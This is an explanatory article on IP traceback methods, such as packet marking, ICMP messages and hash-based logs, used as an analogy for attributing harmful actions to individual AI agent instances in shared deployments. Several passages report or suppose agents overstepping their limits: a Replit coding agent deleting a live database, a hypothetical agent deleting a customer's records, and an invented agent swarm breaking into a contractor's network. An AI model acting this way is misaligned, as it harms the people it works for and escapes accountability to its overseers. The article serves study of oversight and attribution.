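# IP traceback and the problem of attributing harmful actions to individual AI agents in shared deployments

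## The problem of finding one source in shared traffic

IP traceback means finding where internet traffic came from without trusting the source address it carries. Most of the methods date from around 2000, when network researchers wanted to find the machines behind anonymous flooding attacks. People who run AI agents, or are harmed by them, now face a similar problem. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. When one of many agents does harm, someone has to identify it, and the traffic that reached the victim may contain very little evidence of which agent was responsible.

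### Packets, routers and false addresses

Computers send data across the internet in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header. The header contains the IP addresses of the packet's source and destination, which are numbers that identify machines on the network. Routers, the machines that join networks together, forward the packet from source to destination. Each router reads the destination address and passes the packet to a neighbouring router on the way there. It does not need the source address to do this, and it normally keeps no record of the packet.

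A packet's source address lets the receiver reply. The sending machine fills it in, and nothing in the protocol checks it. *Network Support for IP Traceback* (Savage, Wetherall and colleagues, 2001) quotes Morris's 1985 remark on this weakness: "the source host itself fills in the IP source host id". A sender that doesn't want a reply can therefore use any address, much as a letter with a false return address still arrives. This is called spoofing.

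Spoofing suits flooding attacks because the attacker doesn't need replies. In a flood, one form of denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so much traffic that the target runs out of capacity and its legitimate users get slow service or none. The attack works only while it occupies the target's resources, so most attacks consist of thousands or millions of packets. Savage and colleagues cite figures showing that reports of such attacks to the Computer Emergency Response Team rose by 50% a year between 1989 and 1995, and a 1999 survey in which 32% of respondents had detected attacks on their own sites.

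When an attacker floods a web shop with packets that carry false source addresses, the shop's staff can inspect each packet's contents, its arrival time and the router that delivered it. But the source addresses belong to machines that had no part in the attack, or to no machine at all, and the attacker can change them from one packet to the next. Blocking those addresses does not stop the flood and may shut out customers. The routers along the packets' actual route kept no record of them, so the staff cannot trace the packets back to the machine that sent them.

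One remedy for false source addresses is ingress filtering, in which a company that connects customers to the internet drops any outgoing packet whose source address does not belong to the customer who sent it. Savage and colleagues judged in 2001 that a significant fraction of these companies, perhaps the majority, did not do this. Even if all of them did, an attacker could still forge the address of any of the hundreds or thousands of machines in its own network, and the victim could identify only the network. Filtering therefore shrinks the candidate set, which is the set of sources that the evidence so far leaves possible, but does not reduce it to one.

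Traceback uses evidence other than the source address. In probabilistic packet marking, the best-known method, routers write fragments of the route into randomly chosen packets. Even when this works perfectly, it leads only to a machine. The attacker may have broken into that machine and be directing it from somewhere else, or may have sent requests in the victim's name to innocent machines, whose replies then flood the victim. For this reason, Savage and colleagues aimed only to find the machines that directly generate the attack traffic and the path it takes. They regarded a complete solution, one good enough for law enforcement, as an open problem.

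### How an agent acts on the outside world

A language model only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model joined to a harness, a program that runs a loop. Each turn of the loop starts with a model call, in which the harness sends the model its instructions, the task history and a list of available tools. The model plans a step, and its reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as open a web page or change a row in a database. The harness turns that request into network traffic, sends it to the relevant service and returns the outcome to the model as new input. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and history of actions, and the same software can run as hundreds of instances at once.

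Most operators, the people or organisations that deploy agents, rent the model from a provider, a company that hosts it and logs calls to it. The harness therefore sends model calls to the provider and actions to the outside service, and these two parties have no contact with each other.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, build their analysis on this split. They assume that the provider keeps the input, output, time, account and session of every model call for a limited period. The account is the customer record under which the provider logs calls, and a session is a series of calls that the provider records as belonging together. The provider does not see the agent's tools, the machine on which the harness runs or the actions that follow from the model's output. The outside service can record those actions in full but cannot see the model calls behind them.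 So neither party can link an action to an account from its own records. Only the operator could record both the calls and the actions, and it may not have done so. If the operator runs a model on its own hardware, there is no provider log, and Chocron and colleagues set this case aside.

The outside service usually requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, before it accepts an action. Programs often use a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person and is separate from the operator's account at the model provider. Google Cloud's audit logs record which service account made a change, but not which application used that account. Google Cloud warns that customers who let several applications share one service account may therefore be unable to trace activity to the right application.

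A shared credential is a key, token or login that several agents or people use, and agents have made sharing more common. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, says the practice of people giving agents their own logins has spread quickly. It adds that a static key doesn't prove identity, since any person or program that obtains the key can use it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) states that when an agent acts with a person's login, no downstream log can distinguish its actions from that person's. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies in the US and allied countries listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of adopting agents.

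Many agents or users often reach the internet through one gateway, a machine that makes them all appear under the same address. This arrangement is much older than AI agents, and *Issues with IP Address Sharing* (Ford, 2011) examines it for ordinary internet subscribers. To identify one subscriber behind a shared address, an investigator also needs the source port, a number that separates the connections behind that address, and the exact time, because the gateway reassigns ports. In a crowded network, even a small difference between two clocks can make it unclear who held a port. If the receiving server logged no ports and the gateway logged no destinations, the internet company can only name everybody who was active at the time.

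Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues therefore recommend that internet-facing servers log the port and an accurate time along with the address. These records also help trace an agent's actions, but only to a machine behind the gateway, and one machine can run many agent instances.

### Four answers to "who did this?"

An investigator who asks who was behind a harmful action may be after any of four things.

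| Answer | What it identifies | Who is best placed to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The computer or gateway from which the request arrived | The victim, from the address in its own log |
| Account | The customer record under which the provider logged the model calls | The provider |
| Operator | The person or organisation that deployed the agent | Whoever issued the credential, or the provider through its customer records |
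| Agent instance | The one running copy whose output led to the request | The operator, if its harness kept records for each instance |

Identifying the machine, account, operator or instance behind an action does not necessarily identify the others. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. Suppose the affected company finds the address of a rented cloud machine in its log. The address identifies the machine, but not the account, operator or instance. If the cloud company then names the firm that rents the machine, the operator is known too. But if that firm runs forty price-monitoring agents there without separate records for each, it cannot tell which one went wrong. The cloud company's account records will not identify the agent either if all forty use the same account.

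Investigators may also have a name for an AI instance but no account or operator to attach it to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented story in which a swarm of household agents breaks into a defence contractor's network while trying to improve somebody's internet connection. The records show that an AI calling itself a particular numbered build of Claude, Anthropic's model, approved one of the routes, but nobody claims it. Because the AI supplied the name itself, the name is no more reliable than a source address filled in by the sender. Real cases can be nearly as difficult. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company was already reconstructing the attacker's actions before anyone had connected them to OpenAI.

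The literature on governing agents mostly works with two questions. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action). Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification for linking an action to some human, and "thick" identification for telling AI agents apart as actors with stable goals of their own, which requires more than identifying a running copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for a way to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

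In the table's terms, these questions are about the agent instance and the operator. The machine and the account matter mainly as steps towards those two. They have separate rows because an investigator often finds them first and can easily mistake either for the end of the search. Of the four, the instance has the least developed methods of identification. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identifiers for particular AI system instances as one of several early-stage approaches, with no evidence yet that they would work at scale.

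### Two hundred agents behind one gateway

The methods can be compared using one invented case. A retailer runs a database of customer records and hires a contractor to keep the records in order. The contractor, who is the operator, deploys 200 agent instances. They all log in with one service account issued by the retailer and reach the database through the contractor's gateway. They all run on the same model, under one account with one provider.

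Most of the instances do ordinary work, such as looking up orders, correcting misspelt addresses and merging duplicate entries. Merging sometimes means deleting the surplus copy, so the service account has permission to delete. Then one instance sends a request to delete all the retailer's data on a customer who had not asked for this. The database checks the credential, finds it valid and carries out the request.

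The accident is plausible. NIST warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets, and Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live production database.

The retailer and its customer are the victims, and the retailer's log is fairly good. It records the time of the request, the gateway's address, the name of the service account and the exact command, as well as every other request made under that account that day. If the retailer followed the advice about shared addresses, the log also records the source port.

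The retailer cannot see which of the 200 instances sent the request. It also cannot see the model call that came just before, the session that call belonged to, what the instance had been reading, or whether another instance had passed it the task. From the log alone, it could not tell whether the traffic came from 200 instances or one busy program, or rule out that a member of the contractor's staff with a copy of the key had sent the request.

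The retailer knows the machine, which is the gateway, and the operator, which is the contractor it issued the credential to. It could probably get the account by telephoning the contractor. But it still doesn't know which instance is at fault, and it has to act without knowing. Disabling the service account would stop 200 instances, nearly all of them doing useful work, while leaving it running would let the faulty instance carry on. Ford describes the same problem with shared addresses, where a server that blocks an address after one user's failed logins locks out everybody else behind it.

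The web shop could not trust any source address in the flood, so traceback had to find a sender without relying on those addresses. In the retailer's log, both the address and the credential are genuine, and ingress filtering would have let every packet through. The retailer can follow the address to the contractor's gateway without any special method, but 200 possible senders are behind that gateway.

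## How probabilistic packet marking rebuilds a path

The staff of the flooded web shop can't trust anything the attacker wrote in a packet. But every packet passes through the routers between the attacker and the shop, which the attacker normally doesn't control. In packet marking, these routers add information, called marks, to packets to show where the packets have been. The victim works backwards from the marks that arrive to rebuild the path.

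In probabilistic packet marking, each router marks a packet with a small fixed probability p, called the marking probability, and the mark has a fixed size. One packet reveals only a piece of the route, but a flood contains enough packets to supply the rest. Savage and colleagues, who first worked out packet marking in depth in 2000 and 2001, chose this over the more obvious design, in which every router appends its address to every packet so that a single packet carries the whole route. They rejected that design because adding data to a packet in flight is slow for a router, the packet may not have room for a list of unknown length, and an attacker could fill any reserved space with false entries.

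### Node sampling

The simplest version reserves one 32-bit field in the packet header, enough for one router's address. Each router that forwards the packet writes its own address there with probability p, replacing whatever the field held.

Suppose a router is d hops from the victim, counting the last router before the victim as one hop away. Its mark reaches the victim only if the router marks the packet, which has probability p, and the d−1 routers after it all leave the mark alone, which each does with probability 1−p. The routers choose independently, so the probabilities multiply:

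p(1−p)^(d−1)

The farther a router is from the victim, the fewer packets arrive carrying its address. If the marking probability p were 1/2, half of the packets would carry the nearest router's address, a quarter the next router's and an eighth the one after that. The victim can therefore put the routers in order of distance by counting how often each address appears.

Node sampling is slow, though. The attacker can write a false address into the field before sending, and Savage and colleagues show that the method withstands this only if p is above 0.5. With p that high, nearer routers overwrite almost everything that distant ones write. At p = 0.51 on a route of 15 routers, the victim needs more than 42,000 packets on average to see the farthest router's address once, and over seven times as many to be 95% sure of the order. The method also fails against several attackers at once, because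 routers on different routes but at the same distance produce the same counts.

### Edge sampling

Savage and colleagues solved both problems by recording links between neighbouring routers, which they call edges. The header now needs a "start" field and an "end" field for the two routers, and a "distance" field that counts the hops since a router wrote the mark. In simplified form, the procedure is:

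```
Each router R, for each packet:
    draw a random number x between 0 and 1
    if x < p:
        start = R
        distance = 0
    else:
        if distance == 0:
            end = R
        distance = distance + 1

The victim, for each packet received:
    if distance == 0:
        add a link from start to the victim
    else:
        add a link from start to end, at that distance
then:
    remove links whose distance does not fit their place
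    read off the routes that lead back from the victim
```

For example, an attacker's packets might pass through routers A, B and C, in that order, to reach the victim. If A chooses to mark a packet and B and C don't, A writes its address as the start and sets the distance to 0. Because the distance is 0, B writes its own address as the end and raises the distance to 1. C raises it to 2. This packet gives the victim the link from A to B. A packet that B chooses to mark and C doesn't gives the link from B to C, and a packet that C marks shows that C is next to the victim. The victim joins these links to rebuild the route and no longer has to infer the order of the routers from counts.

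The distance field also limits forgery. An attacker can write a false link and any distance into a packet, but every router that doesn't mark the packet adds one to the distance, and the counter stops at its maximum instead of returning to zero. On a route of d routers, a forged mark therefore arrives with a distance of at least d, while genuine marks arrive with d−1 or less. The attacker can invent routers farther from the victim than itself, but none in between. This protection works for any p, so p can be small.

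### How many packets the victim needs

The farthest router's mark is the rarest. If each router marks a packet with probability p and the path has d routers, the victim must receive 1/(p(1−p)^(d−1)) packets on average to get one with that mark. A nearer router's mark may still be missing when it arrives.

Savage and colleagues bound the total wait using the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys boxes of cereal, each containing one of d equally likely coupons, and wants the full set. When i coupons are missing, the next box contains one of them with probability i/d, so the collector buys d/i boxes on average to get one. These waits, from i = d down to i = 1, add up to roughly d(ln d + 0.58) boxes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

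Router marks are not equally likely, so Savage and colleagues treat every mark as if it were as rare as the farthest router's, which can only lengthen the estimate. A packet carries at most one mark, so the chance that it brings a mark from some router on the route is then d × p(1−p)^(d−1). The victim needs about d ln d such packets, if one leaves out the small constant. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the bound on X, the number of packets needed:

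E(X) < ln(d) / (p(1−p)^(d−1))

With ten routers and p = 1/10, the victim typically needs about 75 packets, a figure that includes the constant.

The best p is a compromise. If p is too small, few packets carry any mark. If it is too large, the nearer routers overwrite the marks of the farther ones. The chance p(1−p)^(d−1) has the derivative (1−p)^(d−2) × (1−dp), which is zero when p = 1/d, so that is where the farthest router's mark is most common. Working out the average wait for that one mark shows how uneven the penalty is:

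| Marking probability | Packets per mark from the farthest of 10 routers | Packets per mark from the farthest of 25 routers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 109 | 127 |
| 0.04 | 36 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 125 |
| 0.25 | 53 | about 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | about 34 million |

A router cannot set p to suit each victim's distance from each attacker, so one value has to work for all routes. Savage and colleagues chose 1/25, because few internet routes have more than 25 hops. This is lower than ideal on shorter routes but lengthens the wait only slightly, whereas a p that is too high for a long route can make the wait hopelessly long.

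### Fitting a link into 16 bits

Two addresses and an 8-bit distance take up 72 bits, more than the packet header can spare. Savage and colleagues therefore reuse the 16-bit IP identification field, which receiving machines use only to reassemble packets that were split because they were too big for some link. They cite measurements showing that fewer than 0.25% of packets are split.

To fit a link into the field, the scheme first combines its two addresses into one by exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing the result with either original string gives the other. If router B's address were 1010 and router C's 0110, their XOR would be 1100, and XORing 1100 with C's 0110 would give B's 1010. The router next to the victim has no later router to combine with, so its address arrives unchanged. The victim uses that address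 to decode the next router's, and continues outwards one hop at a time.

The resulting 32 bits are still too many for the 16-bit field, so routers send them in pieces. Each router computes a 32-bit hash of its address, a kind of checksum that anyone can recompute, and interleaves the bits of the hash with those of the address. It cuts these 64 bits into eight fragments of 8 bits each. When it marks a packet, it writes one fragment, chosen at random, and the next router combines this by XOR with its own fragment from the same position. The field then holds the fragment (8 bits), its position among the eight (3 bits) and the distance (5 bits, enough for 31 hops). Once the victim has all eight fragments of a link, it puts them together, decodes the address and checks that the hash matches.

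The victim must now collect k fragments from each of d routers, or kd in all. Each particular fragment arrives with a probability of at least p(1−p)^(d−1)/k, because a router that marks a packet picks one of its k fragments. The same coupon argument gives

E(X) < k ln(kd) / (p(1−p)^(d−1))

For eight fragments, ten routers and p = 1/25, the numerator is 8 × ln 80, or about 35.1, and the denominator is 0.04 × 0.96^9, or about 0.0277. The bound is therefore about 1,270 packets, which Savage and colleagues describe as slightly under 1,300. The constant the formula leaves out would add about 170. They estimate that the victim needs at most 2,150 packets to be 95% sure of the full route. Many floods send that many within seconds.

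Their simulations agree fairly well with the formula. They ran 1,000 random trials for each route length, and rebuilding most routes took between 1,000 and 2,000 packets. Even the longest routes very probably needed no more than 4,000. The formulas overestimated the simulated results by at most 30%.

Reusing the field for marking can corrupt the reassembly of packets that travel in pieces, and it conflicts with part of IPsec, a security standard that detects changes to the header. IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, has no identification field. Savage and colleagues suggested using another IPv6 field, which would roughly triple the number of packets needed.

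### Why many attackers break the reconstruction

The compression makes it hard to trace several attackers at once. Each fragment arrives with its position and its distance but nothing to show which router sent it. When the attackers' routes pass through different routers at the same distance, the victim can't tell which fragments belong together and has to try every combination. If packets could carry full links, each route would supply its own links, and the number of packets needed would grow in proportion to the number of attackers.

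With m routers at one distance and k fragments each, there can be m^k combinations. A wrong combination passes a hash check of h bits with probability 1/2^h, so the chance of accepting at least one false link is at most

1 − (1 − 1/2^h)^(m^k)

With ten routers at the same distance and eight fragments per router, the victim tests 100 million combinations against a 32-bit hash, and the chance that a wrong one matches is about 2%. With twenty routers, there are 25.6 billion combinations, and about six wrong ones should match by chance. XOR encoding adds more false matches because the victim must decode each combination with every router it has already accepted one hop nearer. If there are also twenty of those, the expected number of false matches rises to about 120 at that distance alone.

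Savage and colleagues acknowledged that their compressed scheme had serious limitations even in moderate distributed attacks. They expected false links to die out quickly, because a false router would have to pass another hash check at the next hop. Song and Perrig (2001), in *Advanced and Authenticated Marking Schemes for IP Traceback*, found that with enough attackers false routers multiply instead, because the victim uses each one as another starting point for decoding the next distance and so produces more false routers there.

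Song and Perrig simulated attacks on a map of real internet routes from one machine to 103,402 destinations. They picked attackers at random from these destinations and counted false positives, meaning routers that the reconstruction wrongly placed on an attack route. With 20 attackers, the original scheme produced more than 100 false positives and took over a day on a 500 MHz workstation. Running the reconstruction with more attackers would have taken too long, so they calculated those results from formulas. With 25 attackers, the scheme would produce thousands of false positives and would not finish within a week.

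Their remedy is to give the victim a map of the routers around it, so that a mark needs only enough information to identify a router among the candidates on the map, not its full address. In the simpler of their two main schemes, each router writes an 11-bit hash of its address, combined by XOR with a different hash of the next router's address. The other 5 bits hold the distance. The victim starts from the routers next to it and works outwards, checking at each step only the neighbours shown on the map. Because marks are no longer split into fragments, the victim needs less than an eighth as many packets and has no combinations of fragments to try.

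An 11-bit hash has only 2,048 possible values, so when many routers lie at the same distance, some innocent ones will match by chance. This scheme copes with about 50 attackers. To handle more, Song and Perrig let each router choose among eight hash functions. The mark then consists of 3 bits identifying the function, an 8-bit hash and the 5-bit distance. An innocent router may match under one function but is unlikely to match under all eight. When the victim accepts only routers that match under all eight, the scheme copes with 1,500 attackers and gives 20 false positives with 2,000. Reconstruction takes under 100 seconds. This strict rule needs about as many packets as the original scheme. The victim can also start with a looser rule and fewer packets, then tighten the rule as more arrive.

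The comparison somewhat favours the new schemes, because Song and Perrig generated the attacks from the same set of routes they used as the victim's map, so the map contained every attack route. They argue that real maps would be good enough, since tools available at the time could trace routes to over 100,000 destinations a day, and the victim could draw up the map after the attack. Extra or outdated routes do little harm, but the method cannot identify a router that is missing from the map. Dean, Franklin and Stubblefield had proposed an algebraic scheme that needs no map, but according to Song and Perrig, the number of packets it needs grows with the square of the number of attackers.

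### Forged marks

A packet crosses a route of d routers unmarked with probability (1−p)^d, and the victim then receives a mark that the sender wrote. At p = 1/25, about 66% of packets escape marking on a route of ten routers, and 36% on a route of 25. The farthest router's mark, which matters most, arrives in fewer than 3% of packets on either route. The attacker can therefore send far more false marks than the victim will receive true ones from that router.

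The distance field keeps these false marks away from the route itself, but they can confuse its far end. Park and Lee (2001), in *On the Effectiveness of Probabilistic Packet Marking for IP Traceback*, calculate how much uncertainty this creates. In their model, the attacker chooses m other machines that might plausibly connect to the same first router as it does. In each packet it writes a false link from one of them, chosen at random. The victim cannot tell the m false sources from the true one if each false link arrives as often as the true link. The attacker's unmarked packets must therefore be m times as common as the farthest router's marks:

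(1−p)^d = m × p(1−p)^(d−1)

This simplifies to m = 1/p − 1, which does not depend on the length of the route. The attacker can create only one convincing false source at p = 1/2, but 24 at p = 1/25, the value Savage and colleagues recommend.

The victim would therefore prefer a large p, but if p is too large, the farthest router's mark may never arrive. Park and Lee require that N × p(1−p)^(d−1) ≥ 1, which means the victim can expect at least one such mark among the attack's N packets. If routers use the best p that this condition allows, the attacker can create at most d−1 equally convincing false sources. For floods of thousands of packets or more and routes of up to 25 hops, Park and Lee find that the victim can narrow the source to between two and five equally likely sites. They conclude that marking is effective against an attack from a single source.

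That conclusion and the prospect of a quick reconstruction depend on different values of p. For 100,000 packets and 25 routers, the largest p that meets Park and Lee's condition is about 0.35. At that value, the farthest router's mark arrives only once in about 100,000 packets, compared with once in 67 at p = 1/25. A network has to choose between a fast trace with up to 24 decoys at the end and a much slower one with only one or two.

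Attackers can do better by spreading the flood over many machines. Each machine sends fewer packets, so the victim needs a smaller p to receive any mark from the farthest router, and a smaller p allows more false sources per machine. The victim's uncertainty therefore grows faster than the number of machines. Paruchuri, Durresi and Jain, in *On the (in)effectiveness of probabilistic marking for IP traceback under DDoS attacks*, found that attackers don't need to plan their forgeries so carefully, because random marks are enough to impede the trace in a distributed attack.

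The victim can discard routes that enter a customer's network and then continue into a carrier's, because, as Savage and colleagues point out, genuine routes do not normally do this. It can also test whether two networks really connect. A more general defence is to authenticate the marks, an idea that Savage and colleagues outline and Song and Perrig develop in detail. This would also stop a router under an attacker's control from forging other routers' marks.

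Song and Perrig authenticate marks with message authentication codes because digital signatures, the standard method, are much too large for the field and too slow to compute for so many packets. A message authentication code is a short code that a router computes from a message and a secret key. Here the message is the router's address and some information from the packet, such as its source and destination addresses. Nobody without the key can compute a valid mark, and including the packet information makes it hard to copy a valid mark from one packet to another.

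The victim needs the keys to check the marks, but a router cannot share a secret with every possible victim in advance. Song and Perrig therefore have each router use a new key for each short period, say ten seconds, and publish it a little later. The victim stores the packets with their arrival times, downloads the published keys and checks each mark against the key for its period. An attacker can read the published key too, but can no longer use it to forge marks because its period has passed. The routers' and victim's clocks need to agree only to within a few seconds. To prevent anyone from substituting false keys, each router uses a series in which anyone can compute all the earlier keys from a given key but none of the later ones, and it signs the start of the series beforehand.

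### Header space against packets

Savage and colleagues fitted each mark into 16 bits, and later researchers reduced this to 13. Adler (2002) found in *Tradeoffs in Probabilistic Packet Marking for IP Traceback* that one bit is enough when an attack follows a single route.

His method encodes the route in the proportion of packets that arrive with the bit set to 1. In a network where each router has two incoming links, left and right, a string of n bits describes the route, and each router on it only has to report whether the packet came from the left (0) or the right (1). In an idealised version, a router leaves the bit unchanged if it already matches the value to be reported, and otherwise flips it half of the time. Each router thus halves the probability that the bit is 1 and, if it has a 1 to report, adds a half.

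Suppose three routers, from the farthest to the nearest, report 1, 0 and 1, and the attacker sets the bit to 0. The probability that the bit is 1 is 1/2 after the farthest router, 1/4 after the middle one and 5/8 at the victim. In binary, 5/8 is 0.101, and the digits after the point encode the route, starting from the victim. Adler's actual protocol changes these probabilities slightly so that the attacker's choice of the starting bit cannot make two routes look alike.

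Adler's protocol needs roughly 2^(2n) packets for the victim to read n binary digits. The victim must measure the proportion to within about 1/2^n, and the measurement error shrinks only with the square root of the number of packets. Adler also proves that every one-bit protocol needs at least on the order of 2^n packets.

Extra header bits help dramatically. For b bits, Adler proves that any protocol in which routers keep no memory of earlier packets needs at least on the order of

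2^b × 2^(n/2^b)

packets to identify the route more often than not. Each added bit halves the exponent n/2^b. If the route takes 64 bits to describe, the factor 2^(n/2^b) is 65,536 with two header bits, 256 with three and 16 with four. So the number of packets rises exponentially with the length of the description but falls doubly exponentially with the number of header bits. Adler's own protocol follows the same pattern with an exponent about four times as large, which leaves a wide gap between what he proved necessary and what he could achieve.

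When packets come along several routes, tracing them requires a minimum number of header bits, however many packets the victim receives. Adler proves that tracing k routes takes at least log2(2k−1) bits, which means two bits for two routes and nine for 200. To see why one bit isn't enough for two routes, suppose the bit would be 1 in 20% of packets from one possible route, 50% from a second and 80% from a third. If half of all packets arrive with a 1, the attacker may have used only the second route or split the packets evenly between the other two. With more packets, the victim could measure the 50% more precisely but still couldn't distinguish the two cases.

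### Later refinements

Much later research tried to reduce the waste from overwriting. Brust and Kiremire (2016), in *A Concise Network-Centric Survey of IP Traceback Schemes*, compare ten schemes. In one of them, the Tabu Marking Scheme, a router never overwrites an existing mark. In another, a router that picks an already marked packet marks the next unmarked packet instead, which lowers the bound on the number of packets needed from ln(d)/(p(1−p)^(d−1)) to ln(d)/p. But a rule against overwriting may protect a forged mark, unless routers can recognise it as false. Brust and Kiremire could not say which scheme was best because researchers had used different measures and different simulated networks. Most tested their schemes on simple trees with one route from each attacker, whereas the real internet has alternative routes.

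Marks can also identify units larger than routers. *A practical and robust inter-domain marking scheme for IP traceback* (Gao and Ansari, 2007) describes a way to mark packets with the autonomous system (a network under one organisation's control) they pass through. On internet measurement data, the scheme needed as much as 90.67% fewer marked packets on average and produced far fewer false positives, but its traces lead to a network rather than a particular router.

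The victim also has to decide when to stop collecting packets. The formula of Savage and colleagues gives the expected number needed for a known route length, but the victim doesn't know the length. *Algorithms for Reconstructing DDoS Attack Graphs Using Probabilistic Packet Marking* (Barak-Pelleg, Berend and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rules that don't require it. The simpler rule is to stop as soon as the links form an unbroken chain from the victim, with no stray links farther out. Under the more cautious rule, a victim with a chain of j links also calculates the probability that one more router exists and that no packet so far has carried its mark. The victim stops only when this probability falls below a chosen limit.

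Barak-Pelleg and colleagues tested the rules in 10 million simulated attacks by a single attacker, with 25 links, p = 1/25 and marks that carry whole links rather than fragments:

| Stopping rule | Packets collected, on average | Full route found |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first unbroken chain | 167 | 87% |
| Stop when the chance of a missed router is below 5% | 222 | 99% |
| Stop at the bound of Savage and colleagues | 214 | 77% |

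The simplest rule works because links arrive in a quite mixed order, so the nearest ones seldom form a short chain that looks complete. On long routes the nearest link arrives, on average, after about 38% of the others and the farthest after about 62%. By the time the victim has an unbroken chain, it has usually seen some distant links too, and any gap before them shows that it must keep waiting. Barak-Pelleg and Berend (2023), in *The Time for Reconstructing the Attack Graph in DDoS Attacks*, also derived a more exact formula for the expected number of packets on long routes. For 25 links it gives 179, compared with a simulated average of 178 and an older bound of 214. All of these figures assume that the victim can tell attack packets from ordinary ones.

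The technique is also used to measure networks that aren't under attack. *Deterministic and Probabilistic P4-Enabled Lightweight In-Band Network Telemetry* (2024) describes PINT, a system in which switches add their measurements to packets at random and the receiver reconstructs the path from many packets. Network owners can use it on their own equipment, where forged marks are much less of a concern. But PINT still needs enough packets from the same flow to reconstruct the path, so it works poorly for short exchanges.

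## Tracing by logs, router messages and timing

Probabilistic marking needs a large number of packets and alters them in transit. Other researchers of the same period proposed alternatives. A router could send the victim a separate message about a packet or keep a record of what it forwarded, or the first router on the route could do all the marking. If the attacker works through another machine, these methods trace the packets only as far as that machine. To trace further, researchers compare the timing of the packets that enter and leave it.

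### Separate messages from routers

Routers already send short messages in a format called ICMP, for example to report errors. In March 2000, Steven Bellovin of AT&T chaired a meeting at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, on using these messages for traceback. The announcement, NANOG's *47th IETF* (2000), describes a plan in which a router would pick about one packet in 20,000 and send the packet's destination what it knew about the previous hop.

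*ICMP Traceback Messages* (Bellovin, Leech and Taylor, 2003) specifies what the messages contain. When a router picks a packet, it copies the header and some of the contents into a message, then adds the time and identifies the link on which the packet arrived, the link on which it left, or both. Routers at the two ends of a link use the same identifier for it, so if router A reports sending a packet over a link and router B reports receiving one over the same link, the victim knows that A comes just before B on the path. Each message also starts with a hop counter of 255, which every later router lowers by one, so the victim can work out how far away the router that sent it is.

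These messages don't overwrite one another as marks do, so the victim receives them as often from a distant router as from a near one. In the 2003 version, however, a router sends half of its messages to the packet's destination and half to its source address, so the victim gets only about one message from each router per 40,000 packets. By the coupon argument, a victim at the end of a ten-router route needs about 40,000 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10), or 117,000, packets to get a message from all ten, compared with about 1,300 for probabilistic marking. With 20 routers on a route, the messages add only about 0.1% to the traffic.

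The messages to the source address are meant for reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends innocent machines requests that carry the victim's address as their source. Routers between the attacker and those machines would therefore send some of their messages to the victim. Bellovin and colleagues still warn that when an attacker induces innocent machines to send the traffic, the victim can trace it only to those machines. That is true if the attacker controls the machines by some means other than forged requests, but it seems too pessimistic about reflection attacks.

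Sending separate messages leaves the original packet intact, so it avoids the problems that marking causes with split packets and IPsec. But a firewall may block the messages, and an attacker can send false ones. To guard against forgery, routers authenticate each message with a secret key that they publish later, much as in Song and Perrig's marking scheme. Bellovin and colleagues had not settled how often routers should change keys, or how to stop an attacker from filling the victim's storage with false messages. They expected the method to work only when a fairly small number of sources send a lot of traffic.

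### One mark from the first router

Belenky and Ansari (2003), in *IP Traceback With Deterministic Packet Marking*, argue that the victim has little use for the whole route, because packets from one sender may take different routes and internet companies are reluctant to reveal how their networks are laid out. The packets still enter the network at the same point. In deterministic packet marking, only the first router adds a mark, and it does so to every packet that comes in from a customer. This overwrites any false mark from the attacker, and later routers don't change it.

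The mark is the 32-bit address of the interface through which the packet entered the router. The scheme uses 17 bits of the header, made up of the 16-bit identification field and one spare bit, so the router splits the address into two halves, writes one of them at random and sets the spare bit to show which. If the router alternated between the halves, an attacker could send every other packet somewhere else, so that only one half ever reached the victim.

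After n packets, the chance that the victim has both halves is

1 − 2 × (1/2)^n

because there are two ways to have received only one half, each with probability (1/2)^n. Belenky and Ansari say that seven packets are enough for 99%, but the formula gives 98.4% for seven and 99.2% for eight. Either way, the victim needs far fewer packets than with probabilistic marking.

The victim uses the packets' source address to decide which halves of a router's address belong together, so an attacker who keeps changing the source address can confuse the trace. With ten attackers behind ten routers, the victim might hold ten first halves and ten second halves, which combine into 100 addresses, only ten of them correct. Belenky and Ansari suggest that routers also send a hash of their full address in some of the marks so that the victim can check each combination, though this takes more packets.

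The scheme also depends on packets being marked at every entrance to the network. If an internet provider doesn't mark its customers' packets, the company that carries its traffic must treat that provider as a possible attacker and mark the packets where the two networks meet, so the trace ends there. Belenky and Ansari (2008), in *Internet deployment of DPM-based IP Traceback*, acknowledge that the method, unlike other marking schemes, cannot be introduced in only some parts of the internet.

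### Logs that can trace a single packet

Snoeren, Partridge and colleagues (2001) point out in *Hash-Based IP Traceback* that a single well-chosen packet could disable some widely used operating systems and routers. Tracing such a packet requires routers to keep a record of it. Storing whole packets was impractical because a router with 16 fast links would have needed 1.2 terabytes for one minute of traffic, and anyone who broke into it could have read the packets' contents.

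The Source Path Isolation Engine (SPIE) stores only a kind of fingerprint of each packet. The router makes it from the parts of the header that normally stay the same along the route and the first 8 bytes of the contents, 28 bytes in all. In a sample of almost a million packets from a university's internet connection, fewer than one in 100,000 had the same 28 bytes as a different packet.

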